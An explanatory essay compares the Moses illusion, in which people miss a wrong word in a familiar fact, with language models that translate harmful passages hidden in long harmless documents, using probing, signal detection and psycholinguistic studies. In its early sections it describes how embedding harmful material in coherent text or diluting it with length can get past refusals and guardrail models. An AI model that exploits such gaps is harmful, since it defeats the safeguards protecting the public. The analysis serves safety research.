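# Do language models miss harmful requests in coherent text the way people miss wrong words?

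## What it would mean for a language model to read shallowly

A semantic illusion is a failure to notice a wrong word in a question or statement despite knowing the fact it contradicts. The best-known example is the Moses illusion. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Psychologists usually attribute the error to some form of shallow processing, in which the reader works out only as much of the sentence's meaning as the task seems to need and doesn't check a name that fits the context. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that early and smaller language models often gave the same answer.

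Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also fail in a way that looks related. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a long document that is mostly harmless but includes a passage explaining how to make a weapon. A model that would refuse to write such a passage may still translate it with the rest. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour in nine models.

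The two cases are similar. In both, an anomaly, meaning a word, claim or request that does not belong in its context, appears in text that otherwise makes sense. The task directs effort away from the anomaly, because the person has to give a number and the model has to translate the text. Both also have what they need to object, since the person knows about Noah and the model refuses the same material when a user asks for it directly.

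But the weapon passage breaches a policy, whereas "Moses" is a factual error. The passage may be accurate in every detail and fit the document around it. It is an anomaly only under a rule about what a model should produce, and people disagree about that rule. The ethics code of the professional translators' international association, which Chu and colleagues cite, requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. In 2025, OpenAI gave its own models nearly the opposite instruction.

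### How a model reads and refuses

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones, in proportions that the model computes anew each time. The model uses the final layer's state at the last position to produce the next token, then appends that token to the sequence and repeats the process.

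Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that, with this layout, when a question follows a text, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text, which hold the question and the cue for the answer. A model may therefore represent a passage well at its own positions and still make little use of it in the reply.

For a language model, "shallow" therefore cannot simply mean "fast". A hurried person skips words and spends less time on predictable ones, but a standard transformer passes every word through the same layers, whether it is "Moses" in place of "Noah" or part of the weapon passage. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which adds computation, but only after they have processed the whole prompt. Transformers do lack some information at the input. They miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they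 receive tokens instead of letters, a limit that Grzankowski and colleagues compare to a perceptual one. A wrong name or a weapon recipe is not hidden from the model in that way. If a transformer reads shallowly, the shallowness must lie in what its internal states carry about the text (the encoding, in Laubrock's terms) or in how much of that information the response uses (the readout).

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. It learns to refuse some requests later, when developers train it on example dialogues and reward the replies that human or AI raters prefer. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other output, one token at a time from the last position.

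A model's refusal may draw on a surprisingly small part of what the model represents about a request. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took 42 matched pairs of requests and swapped parts of one request's internal states into the other, in an open model called OLMo-3. Swapping a wider range of moral features shifted the model's moral judgments further, but it shifted refusals no further than swapping a single signal for harm. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral features. Refusal was therefore shallow in the sense that it used only a small part of the moral content available to the model, which is unrelated to speed. This causal result comes from one model, and a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B suggested instead that refusals draw on broad moral content.

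Many deployed systems add a guardrail model, a separate language model that labels requests or replies safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard series is a widely used example. A chat model asked to translate a text has to judge its safety while translating it. A guardrail model only has to judge, so it is more like a proofreader than someone answering a quiz question. If guardrail models also miss anomalies in coherent text, absorption in the main task cannot fully explain why models miss them.

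### Four explanations of a miss

Suppose, then, that a model has translated the weapon passage without comment. At least four different things could have happened.

When a harmful request is surrounded by harmless text, the model may never represent it as harmful. The model's internal states would then be much the same as for a harmless document, and a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, should fail to tell the two documents apart at any layer. The human equivalent is a reader who never represents "Moses" precisely enough to distinguish it from "Noah".

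Alternatively, the model may have registered the anomaly and responded anyway. In that case, the probe should succeed on the same prompt that produced the translation. Something like this is possible because models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a direction for each in a model's internal states, meaning a pattern of change that researchers can add to those states. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to make models refuse without changing their judgment of harm.

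An easier test is to ask the model whether the document contains anything harmful. A correct answer shows that the model has the relevant knowledge, but not that it detected the harm while translating, because the question is a new task and may prompt processing that the translation did not. Similarly, someone who answers "Noah" when asked who built the Ark may not have thought of the name a minute earlier.

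Length alone may also lower detection, because a hundred words of weapon instructions in a five-thousand-word document are a small share of what the last position has to draw on. This is dilution, the loss of detection because the anomaly is a small share of a long text, whether or not that text is coherent. Dilution is not inevitable, since attention can in principle put most of its weight on one short passage. Where it does occur, scrambled or unrelated filler should lower detection as much as a coherent document of the same length. Chu and colleagues found that detection by four external safeguards fell by at least 0.25 when longer harmless text accompanied the harmful material, but dilution and coherence explain such a drop equally well until someone runs the scrambled control. A failure caused by dilution would also differ from the Moses illusion, because the Moses question is only twelve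 words long and its length can't explain why people miss the wrong name.

Finally, the model may have judged the request differently because of its context, and reasonably so. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to comply with limited requests to translate, summarise or classify text the user had supplied, even where the result would ordinarily be disallowed. It reasoned that this adds little harm, because a user who already has the text gains little from a translation that many simpler tools could provide, and that content moderators need such transformations for legitimate work. The model was still not to add new disallowed content, fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant for harmful use. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in October 2026 in *An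 updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, so the rule is best read as its policy in October 2025.

A model that follows a rule like this one should respond to the purpose of a request, however long or fluent the surrounding text is. It should translate the passage but decline to extend it. Adding unrelated harmless paragraphs should not change its response. Closer reading would not change it either, because the model had already read the whole text. People may sometimes do something similar with the Moses question, when they assume the name is a slip of the tongue and answer the question the speaker evidently meant.

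### Why a count of misses cannot show that perception failed

A model that lets through 40 of 100 harmful documents may be unable to distinguish harmful documents from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them quite well but require a lot of evidence before it objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, separates these two explanations.

The method needs harmless cases as well as harmful ones. A hit is a harmful case that the judge flags, and a miss is a harmful case that the judge lets pass. A false alarm is a harmless case that the judge flags. The theory assumes that each case gives the judge some amount of evidence of harm, that harmful cases give more on average, and that the judge says "harmful" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two quantities then follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

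d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average harmful case and the average harmless one, in units of their spread, and a value of 0 means the judge is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the judge's threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a positive value means the judge is reluctant to say "harmful". Three invented judges show that misses alone reveal little.

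| Judge | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| C | 17% | 17% | 1.91 | 0.00 |

A and B miss equally often, but A separates the cases far better. C separates them as well as A does, and misses less than half as many only because it objects more readily. The same applies to the Moses question, where a false alarm is an objection to a sound question. A participant who suspects a trick in every sentence will notice that Moses is the wrong name, but will also object when the question correctly names Noah.

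Real models show the pattern too. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models with nearly identical accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to call an external tool. One seldom called the tool, even where it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

For refusals, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment on system prompts, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, held the requests fixed and varied those instructions across 13 models. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models showed a difference in that direction. Average sensitivity stayed between 2.25 and 2.46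 across the eight kinds of prompt. The three frontier models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result rests mainly on the ten open models. Still, it makes a criterion shift a plausible explanation whenever surrounding text changes how often a model refuses, and a study that tests only harmful documents cannot rule out that explanation.

The formulas assume that evidence from harmful and harmless cases has the same spread, which may not hold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted a version of the theory that allows unequal spreads to models' confidence in their factual answers and found that the spreads clearly differed. When they differ, d′ calculated from a single pair of rates can change as the threshold moves, so small differences in d′ are not very reliable.

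Even a real fall in d′ would not prove that the model failed to register the anomaly, because d′ is calculated from responses, and a response can fail to use information the model has. Laubrock asked six open models and their further-trained versions whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Probes on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of message with a median d′ of 1.35. The answers of one further-trained model, Gemma 3 12B, had a d′ of −0.81, meaning that it favored the answer "AI" more strongly for human messages than for AI messages. A shift in threshold cannot reverse the ordering, so the problem was in how the answer used the evidence. However, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did at least as well as the probes, with a d′ of 1.73, so a successful probe shows that the information was available, but not whether the model used it.

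Both measures also depend on sorting the cases correctly into harmful and harmless, and people disagree about where the translated document belongs. The translation counts as a miss under the translators' code but as a correct response under OpenAI's 2025 rule, by which a refusal would be a false alarm.

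## Why people miss a wrong word that fits its context

The Moses question is easier to score than the translated weapon passage because nobody disputes that Noah took the animals on the Ark, and an experimenter can check whether a participant knew this.

Erickson and Mattson made that check in the first published experiments on the illusion, in 1981. They asked four general-knowledge questions, each containing a wrong word, and warned participants to report any errors they noticed. They counted an answer such as "two" as an illusion only if a later test showed that the participant knew the fact behind the question. Bohan (2007), in *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, reports that 81% missed "Moses", the highest rate of the four. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, puts the average for all four questions at 52%. It fell to 26.5% in a second experiment, where participants judged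 statements true or false instead of answering questions. With only four items, these averages depend heavily on which items the experimenters chose.

The knowledge check may exclude people who did know the fact. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, point out that participants are tired by the time they reach the check, and that having just read the question about Moses makes them worse at producing the name Noah. In practice, the exclusions seem to make little difference. In an experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) with 40 questions, leaving out every case where the participant failed the check lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%.

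### Three explanations that failed

Perhaps people never take in the wrong name at all. Erickson and Mattson had participants read the questions aloud, and they still missed names that they had just spoken. Someone can pronounce a word without thinking about its meaning, though, so Reder and Kusbit (1991) measured how long participants spent on each word. If people miss "Moses" because they skim it, they should spend less time on it when they miss it. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, summarise the result: participants spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed it. (Eye-tracking gives a finer picture, which a later section takes up.)

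People seem to miss the wrong word rather than notice it and politely overlook it. Reder and Kusbit tested this by giving two groups different instructions. One group had to answer the gist of each question and ignore any errors. The other had to take each question literally and say "can't say" if it contained an error. If people noticed the errors and chose to overlook them, the literal task should have been at least as easy as the gist task. But the gist group was faster and, in one of the experiments, got 76% right, against 57% for the literal group. In that experiment, the literal group still answered 32% of the questions that contained an error as if nothing were wrong.

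This result makes it very unlikely that people consciously decide to ignore the wrong word out of politeness. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they correct the word unconsciously, because a reader who had already replaced "Moses" with "Noah" in this way would also find it easy to answer the intended question and hard to report the error.

Finally, studying the facts beforehand mostly helped people answer questions, and did little to help them notice that a question was wrong. People may know a fact but fail to bring all of it to mind, so Reder and Kusbit had participants first study the true statements, such as "Noah took two animals of each kind on the Ark." In the literal task, correct responses rose from 56% to 69% in one experiment. Averaged over that experiment and a similar one, the illusion rate was 31% for facts that participants had studied and 35% for the rest.

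### Partial matching

Reder and Kusbit concluded that people compare the question with the right memory, but incompletely. In this process, called partial matching, people accept a sentence without checking every word if it overlaps enough with a stored memory. Kamas and colleagues argue that memory has to work this way because information seldom arrives exactly as a person first learned it.

For the Ark question, the process would work roughly like this. The words "animals", "each kind" and "Ark" remind the reader of the story, in which the man is Noah and the number is two. The reader then compares the name in the question with the name in the story, feature by feature, and stops once enough features match. The features below are a simplified illustration.

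| Feature of Noah in the story | Noah | Moses | Goliath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a man | yes | yes | yes |
| Appears in the Old Testament | yes | yes | yes |
| Is a leader | yes | yes | no |
| Receives messages from God | yes | yes | no |
| Survives the Flood | yes | no | no |

If the reader accepts a name when at least four of its features fit the story, Noah passes with five and Moses with four. Only two of Goliath's features fit, so the reader looks again and notices the error. The reader recalls the answer "two" from the story, so the name "Moses" doesn't interfere with answering.

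The required overlap can change with the situation, much like the criterion in signal detection theory. A reader who insisted on all five features would notice that "Moses" is wrong, but would also have trouble with valid questions that put a familiar fact in unfamiliar words.

Kamas and colleagues tested whether the comparison works on features. Just before the distorted question, they asked about something that sets Moses apart from Noah (which sea did he part?), something the two share (which religions study his story?), or something unrelated. The illusion rate was 30% after a question about a difference, 41% after one about a similarity and 42% after an unrelated one. Büttner notes that the question about a difference improved participants' sensitivity but did not change their general readiness to object. This is good evidence for partial matching, because thinking about Moses helped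 only when it brought up a feature that distinguishes him from Noah.

Reder and Cleeremans (1990) had already sketched how such a process could run in a small neural network trained on true statements like the one about Noah. Each name is a pattern of activity across many input units, and the patterns for Moses and Noah overlap. When the network is given an incomplete sentence about Moses and the Ark, it fills in "two" because the input is close enough to the sentence about Noah. A very different name garbles the output. But the output can't distinguish a question that contains an error from one the network simply can't answer, so the network models the gist task far better than the literal one.

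Reder and Cleeremans varied how many words in the question related to the answer. Participants who had to report errors responded correctly 63% of the time when there were few related words and 34% when there were many. Participants who only had to answer the gist of the question did about equally well in both cases, at 66% and 69%. Partial matching explains the drop, since each additional related word raises the overlap and makes the wrong name a smaller part of the comparison. The result was also early evidence that a fitting context makes an error harder to find, even within a single sentence.

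### Strong and weak impostors

A strong impostor is a wrong word closely related to the right one, such as Moses in place of Noah. A weak impostor is less closely related. Partial matching predicts that people will miss strong impostors more often, and they do. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) asked Dutch participants to judge statements true or false. Participants accepted as true 29% of the statements with a strong impostor and 16% of those with a weak one, such as Adam in place of Noah. When Erickson and Mattson used a name that had almost nothing in common with the right one, such as Nixon, participants noticed it nearly every time.

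People also miss a wrong name more often when they associate it with another word in the sentence. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) had some participants first memorise arbitrary word pairs that linked the impostor to another word in the later statement, such as Adam with Ark. The illusion rate rose from 17% to 32% for weak impostors and from 30% to 44% for strong ones. After this training, people missed Adam about as often as untrained people missed Moses, although Adam had not become any more like Noah. Partial matching can't explain this if it compares only the features of the two names, so readers must also be responding to how strongly the name is associated with the rest of the sentence.

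Hannon and Daneman (2001) varied the impostor and the context separately, using strong or weak impostors in questions with many or few cues to the correct word. Participants read each question aloud.

| Impostor | Correct responses, many cues | Correct responses, few cues |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 53% | 56% |
| Weak | 64% | 68% |

A strong impostor lowered detection by 11 or 12 percentage points, and a context with many cues lowered it by only 3 or 4. The two effects added together, but neither made the other stronger. Skill at reasoning with stored knowledge best predicted who noticed a strong impostor in a weak context. When the context was strong, the better predictor was working memory span, which is how much a person can hold in mind while processing something else. Hannon and Daneman inferred that two mechanisms contribute to the illusion, one for comparing the word with stored knowledge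 and one for resisting the influence of the sentence. The context effect was small, but adding cues to a one-sentence question is a mild manipulation.

The judgment times in van Oostendorp and de Mul's experiment also suggest that "shallow" is a risky word even for people, if it means that they stopped early. Participants took longer to reject a strong impostor than a weak one, as expected if the comparison is harder. But when they wrongly accepted a statement, they took just as long with either kind of impostor, and longer than when they correctly rejected one. Bohan observes that these slow misses may reflect quite deep processing that still fails to find the error.

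### Names that sound alike

Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, proposed that similar sound can produce the same error as similar meaning. They asked people what famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted the question, although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician and that the astronaut was someone else. This Armstrong illusion was as frequent as the Moses illusion when the two kinds of name appeared in identical sentences, and Shafto and MacKay ruled out that participants had misheard the name.

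Their theory also predicted that a wrong name would be even harder to notice if it resembled the right one in both sound and meaning, an effect called the mega-Moses illusion. One example is replacing Andrew Johnson with Lyndon Johnson, who also became president after an assassination. Büttner lists correct response rates of 51% for such names, 70% for names similar only in meaning and 91% for unrelated names. These experiments did not check whether participants knew the facts, so some of the apparent illusions may have been ignorance, which seems likely for questions about presidents named Johnson.

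It is less clear that sound is responsible. As Büttner points out, the two Armstrongs are both famous Americans, and the surname alone fits a question about the first moon landing. A reader who matched "Armstrong" to the astronaut and never checked the first name would make the same mistake even if sound had no separate effect. Erickson and Mattson's results also suggest that sound by itself has little effect. When they used impostors that sounded like the right word, the illusion rates on their four questions were 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%. Separating the two explanations would require names that sound alike but don't share the word that fits the question.

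### Burying the survivors

The most direct human evidence on coherent context comes from Barton and Sanford (1993). They gave readers a short story about a tourist flight from Vienna to Barcelona that crashes in the Pyrenees, scattering wreckage across France and Spain. The authorities are trying to decide where to bury the survivors, and the reader has to say where. Anyone who names a country has missed that survivors are alive.

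Participants can notice this error without knowing any history, and it doesn't involve swapping one name for another in a known fact, as the Moses question does. Survivors and a burial each fit a story about a crash, but burying survivors is absurd. A harmful passage in an otherwise ordinary document may also fit its surroundings and contradict no fact, so it resembles this case more than the Moses question.

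In the first experiment, 60% of participants noticed the problem. When the story used "injured", "wounded" or "maimed" instead of "survivors", only 17.5% did, on average. These words also describe living people, but when Barton and Sanford asked participants to define all four, they mentioned being alive only for "survivors". Detection apparently depends on whether the conflicting part of the meaning comes readily to mind. Adding "surviving" to the other three words raised detection to 66%.

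The phrase "surviving dead" had the opposite effect, and only 23% of readers noticed it. Because the phrase contradicts itself, it should be easier to catch than "survivors" if readers work out the meaning of each phrase before fitting it into the story. But a question about burial leads readers to expect the word "dead", and most seem to have looked no further once they found it.

In another experiment, Barton and Sanford replaced the story with a single question in a questionnaire and changed the type of accident. They also varied the wording and where the accident appeared in the sentence. The table shows how many participants noticed the problem.

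| Wording of the question | Air crash | Bicycle accident |
|---|---|---|
| Accident first, "should the survivors be buried" | 26% | 80% |
| Accident first, "should you bury the survivors" | 44% | 73% |
| Accident last, "should the survivors be buried" | 31% | 73% |
| Accident last, "should you bury the survivors" | 46% | 93% |

Bohan reports that 33% of participants overall noticed the error with the air crash and 80% with the bicycle accident. The questions differed by only a few words, so dilution can't explain the gap. Whether the accident came before or after "survivors" made no reliable difference. A bicycle mentioned later in the sentence still helped participants notice the error, so they had evidently not settled what the word meant when they first read it.

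Barton and Sanford explain this as a check on global fit. A reader first matches the text to a familiar scenario, such as an air disaster, and quickly tests whether each new word is associated with it. A word that passes may get little further analysis. If a word fails, it stands out and the reader examines its meaning more closely. This check compares a word with everything the reader expects of the situation, whereas partial matching compares the question with a particular stored fact. This view makes the training with Adam and Ark easier to understand, because the training strengthened an association without changing any fact about Adam.

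The bicycle result is hard to interpret, though, because bicycle accidents rarely kill anyone. Changing the accident therefore makes the mention of burial surprising, as well as the mention of survivors. Some participants may have stopped at "buried" and only then noticed that the people being buried were survivors. A stranger question may also make people readier to object to anything. The experiment shows that an expected scenario can hide an absurdity, but it does not isolate the effect of how well the one wrong word fits.

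A further experiment added a detail to a question about where to bury the survivors of an air crash. Without the detail, the detection rate for the wrong word, "survivors", was 76%. Saying that the survivors were mostly European, which is useful for deciding where to bury someone, cut the rate to 49%. An irrelevant detail, such as that the crash happened last week, did not change it. The additions were short, so this is a modest test, but it suggests that extra text hides an anomaly by helping the reader with the task.

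### Good-enough processing

Ferreira and colleagues have developed the idea that readers do only as much as the task needs into a broader account, called good-enough processing, in which such errors are a normal part of understanding language. It resembles what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. In most versions of the theory, two processes run side by side. One relies on quick rules of thumb and on what usually happens in the world, and it often finishes before the other, which works out the full grammar.

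Good-enough processing covers misreadings of sentences in which every word is ordinary. Ferreira (2003) gave participants sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man" and asked who did what to whom. Participants made far more mistakes with these passive sentences than with active ones such as "The dog bit the man", and tended to report the plausible event, in which the dog does the biting. Only the grammar shows that the man bit the dog, and a reader who assumes that dogs bite men can skip the harder work of working out the passive. Partial matching concerns names and stored facts, so it doesn't obviously cover these mistakes.

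Readers can also notice that they have misread a sentence and correct only part of the mistake. Christianson and colleagues (2001) used sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Readers at first assume that Anna is dressing the baby, then have to revise when they reach "played". Afterwards they correctly said that the baby played in the crib, but many also said that Anna had dressed the baby, which the sentence doesn't say.

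If readers do only what the task needs, they should process the same word differently in different tasks. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) placed strong and weak impostors near the beginning or the end of sentences. Participants who judged whether whole statements were true had to process everything, and they caught weak impostors more often than strong ones in both positions. Participants who only had to answer the question were slower with a weak impostor than with a strong one when it came early, but not when it came late, presumably because by then they had the gist and no longer cared much about the name. This supports the theory better than another demonstration that people make mistakes, because it shows that processing effort depends on what the task demands. The next section covers the effects of emphasis, mental load, deliberation and warnings, which bear on the same prediction.

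### Or do readers correct the sentence?

Gibson and colleagues (2013) explain many of the same misreadings as sensible corrections. People misspeak, mishear and leave words out, so a listener has good reason to ask what the speaker probably meant. Paape (2024), in *How do linguistic illusions arise*, gives the example "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Taken literally, it has the mother handing her daughter to a candle. The speaker more probably dropped a "to" or swapped two phrases. On this account, a listener weighs how plausible each message is against how easily an error could have turned it into the words that arrived:

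P(message | words) ∝ P(message) × P(words | message)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To apply this to the Ark with invented numbers, suppose that a question about the animals on the Ark is 999 times as likely to be about Noah as about Moses, and that a speaker who means Noah says "Moses" one time in a hundred. A listener who hears "Moses" should then judge Noah about ten times as likely as Moses to be the person meant. Now suppose the same speaker would say "Goliath" only one time in ten thousand, and that a question about Goliath is as rare as one about Moses. A listener who hears "Goliath" should conclude that the speaker probably meant Goliath. Strong impostors should therefore go unnoticed more often than weak ones, as partial matching also predicts.

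Rational correction can also explain the air crash result, because a question about burying the dead is much more likely after an air crash than after a bicycle accident. The effect of the training with Adam and Ark is harder to explain this way, because memorising the pair made participants accept Adam more often but gave them no obvious reason to think that the statement's writer had made a slip.

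Both theories predict that a reader will arrive at the plausible meaning, so that meaning alone can't show which theory is right. Paape identifies whether readers notice the error as the best place to look for a difference. A reader who uses good-enough processing skips a step, so the sentence should seem both understandable and correct. A reader who corrects the sentence performs an extra step, and should often know that something was wrong. The extra step should also tend to make correction slower than good-enough processing.

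Paape tested this with 355 participants and six kinds of sentence that tend to fool people. Participants said whether they understood each sentence and, separately, whether it was formally correct. For five of the six kinds, they more often said that they understood the sentence but that it was incorrect, as rational correction predicts. The exception was sentences like "No test is too difficult to fail", which sounds like a sensible remark about hard tests although its literal meaning is incoherent. In more than 75% of responses to these sentences, participants called them both understandable and correct. Paape concludes that the two processes compete within the same person, along with a tendency to reject a sentence outright, and that the outcome depends partly on the reader and partly on the kind of error.

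The instructions told participants to look for errors, which probably favoured conscious correction over good-enough reading. The response times also didn't fit either theory neatly. Participants were usually quickest when they judged a sentence to be fine, but not for two of the six kinds of sentence.

People who miss "Moses" have often been told to report errors, and Barton and Sanford's participants were surprised when they learned what they had overlooked, so conscious correction explains neither illusion well. Unconscious correction remains possible, because it would leave a reader just as surprised as good-enough processing would. Paape compared a model that allowed for unconscious corrections with one in which the three processes race each other, and the race model predicted the responses better. However, none of the six kinds of sentence in that experiment contained a wrong name in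 a familiar fact, so the result doesn't settle what causes the Moses illusion.

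## What helps people notice the wrong word

If people miss "Moses" because they don't check a name that fits, anything that prompts them to check should help. Psychologists have tried emphasising the name, printing the question in a font that is hard to read, paying for correct answers and giving people more time to think. Most of these changes make people report more errors, but this may be because people become more willing to call any question wrong, rather than better at noticing wrong words. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they also ask questions without a wrong word, and some well-known experiments included none.

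### Emphasising the wrong word

People notice a wrong word more often when the sentence's grammar emphasises it. Someone who asks how many animals Moses took on the Ark wants a number and takes it for granted that Moses was there. Someone who says "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" is making a claim about Moses and taking the animals for granted. Linguists call this a cleft sentence and the emphasised part its focus. In "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark", the focus is on the animals. Brédart and Modolo (1988) had participants judge such statements, in French, as true or false. Participants missed the wrong word only 9.2% of the time when it was in focus, and much more often when it wasn't.

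Subordinate clauses have a similar but smaller effect. Baker and Wagner (1987) asked participants to underline false information in short paragraphs. They found 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses. When "and" joined two equal clauses, they found 78% of errors in one position and 79% in the other, so the difference between main and subordinate clauses came from grammar, not clause order.

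In Erickson and Mattson's second experiment, people judged statements instead of answering questions, and the illusion rate halved. Focus may also have helped here, because the statement "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" begins with the wrong name. But Büttner later compared questions with statements directly and found that questions produced more illusions, so the switch from answering to judging probably explains part of the drop.

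Sanford, Sturt and colleagues studied emphasis with a method that doesn't depend on general knowledge. Participants read a short passage, then read it again and said whether a word had changed. They often missed a change to a closely related word, such as "cider" to "beer", but they noticed more of these changes when a cleft sentence or italics emphasized the word. Emphasis seems to make readers store a more exact meaning, such as cider rather than just a drink. This is good evidence about how precisely people read, but noticing that a word has changed since a moment ago is easier than noticing that it contradicts something learned years ago.

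### Better detection or more suspicion

Kamas and colleagues pointed out that Brédart and Modolo had not included correct versions of their test sentences, such as "It was Noah who took two animals of each kind on the Ark". Participants may have taken the emphasis on a name as a hint that it was wrong, in which case they would have rejected the correct sentences too.

Kamas and colleagues therefore ran a series of experiments with both versions. They measured sensitivity with A′, which is related to d′ and ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. The table compares each manipulation with its control condition, which is listed first. It includes the experiment described earlier, in which a preceding question mentioned something that distinguishes Moses from Noah.

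| Manipulation | Distorted questions caught | Sound questions rejected | A′ | Reliable gain in A′? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the fact beforehand with "NOAH" in capitals | 70% → 75% | 3% → 4% | 0.89 → 0.90 | No |
| Only looking for errors, without answering | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% | 0.79 → 0.83 | No |
| Capitals for the name in the question | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% | 0.79 → 0.83 | Yes |
| The same, counting only facts participants knew | 53% → 66% | 4% → 6% | 0.83 → 0.86 | Yes |
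| A preceding question about a difference | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% | 0.79 → 0.84 | Yes |

Capitals in the question improved sensitivity, but they also made participants more likely to reject any question that contained them. The improvement was small, and whether it appears depends on the measure. When calculated from the average rates in the table, d′ falls from 1.70 to 1.65 in the first experiment with capitals and rises from 1.83 to 1.97 in the second. Even with "MOSES" in capitals, participants answered a quarter of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. Only the preceding question raised sensitivity without reliably changing the criterion. Kamas and colleagues concluded that drawing attention to a word does little unless it also brings out the features that make the word wrong.

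The experiment on looking for errors provides evidence on whether people miss the wrong name because they are busy finding the answer. Participants who didn't have to answer caught far more distorted questions than those who did. However, they couldn't reply "don't know", which made up 19% of the other group's responses to distorted questions. They let through about the same share of distorted questions as the other group (38% against 37%) and rejected twice as many sound ones.

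Kamas and colleagues took this to mean that removing the need to answer had changed only the criterion, but that conclusion is less secure than it looks. A′ rose by 0.035 in this experiment, about as much as the 0.033 gain that counted as reliable in the second experiment with capitals. The experiments with capitals tested each participant in both conditions, whereas this one compared two groups of 26 people, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Looking only for errors may therefore help a little, but it clearly does not remove the illusion.

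### Hard-to-read print

An experimenter can also try to make people read the whole question more carefully, rather than emphasising one word. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tried this by making the print hard to read. They reasoned that people take ease of reading as a sign of familiarity, and scrutinise familiar material less.

In the first experiment, 32 students answered two questions printed in either black Arial or a grey script font. The first asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, and the second asked how many animals Moses took on the Ark. Of the students who read Arial, 88% answered "two" to the Moses question, compared with 53% of those who read the script font. In a second experiment, with 60 students, the distorted question asked what swallowed Joshua, when the biblical figure was Jonah.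 The share who missed the error fell from 47% with the easy font to 23% with the hard one.

But the hard font also seemed to harm answers to the question about cuckoo clocks, which had no wrong word. The share of students who correctly answered "Switzerland" fell from 88% to 53% in the first experiment and from 63% to 50% in the second, where the difference may have been chance. More students said they didn't know, and in the first experiment more also named another country, but they didn't reject the question as faulty. Song and Schwarz concluded that hard print makes people distrust the first answer that comes to mind, which helps when that answer is wrong but hurts when it is right. They also argued that the result counts against a simpler explanation, that hard print just makes people pay more attention, because more attention should not make anyone worse at answering the cuckoo clock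 question.

A later replication supports the main effect but not this argument. *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), a student project, repeated the first experiment online with 52 people. The illusion rate was 92% with the easy font and 69% with the hard one. In a separate write-up of the same data, Kwon (2024) reports how many participants correctly answered "Switzerland" to the question with no wrong word: 50% with the easy font and 58% with the hard one. Since there was no sign that the hard font reduced correct answers to that question, greater attention is again a plausible explanation.

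Neither study is strong evidence. Each group had 15 to 30 people, and each experiment used a single distorted question. In the replication, the difference in illusion rates would not have been statistically significant if one more person in the hard-font group had answered "two".

Research on other tasks also gives little reason to think that hard-to-read print makes people reason more carefully. An experiment with 40 participants found that people did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers, when the font was hard to read. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect. Across more than 7,000 people, the average score was 1.43 out of 3 with easy print and 1.42 with hard print, according to The Learning Scientists (2016).

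This undermines the general claim that difficult print makes people think more analytically, which Song and Schwarz had offered as the likely explanation for the font effect on the Moses illusion. It doesn't refute the effect itself, because solving a puzzle takes more than doubting the obvious answer, whereas a participant who doubts "Moses" has nearly finished the task.

### Warnings, money and expertise

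Warnings alone don't remove the illusion, since most experimenters have warned participants and still found it. Participants might forget the warning or feel that a question deserves an answer, so Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, made an objection to the question one of the four answers shown on screen each time. This made little difference, and participants still chose the answer that ignored the error in 49% of cases in a laboratory experiment and 53% in an online one.

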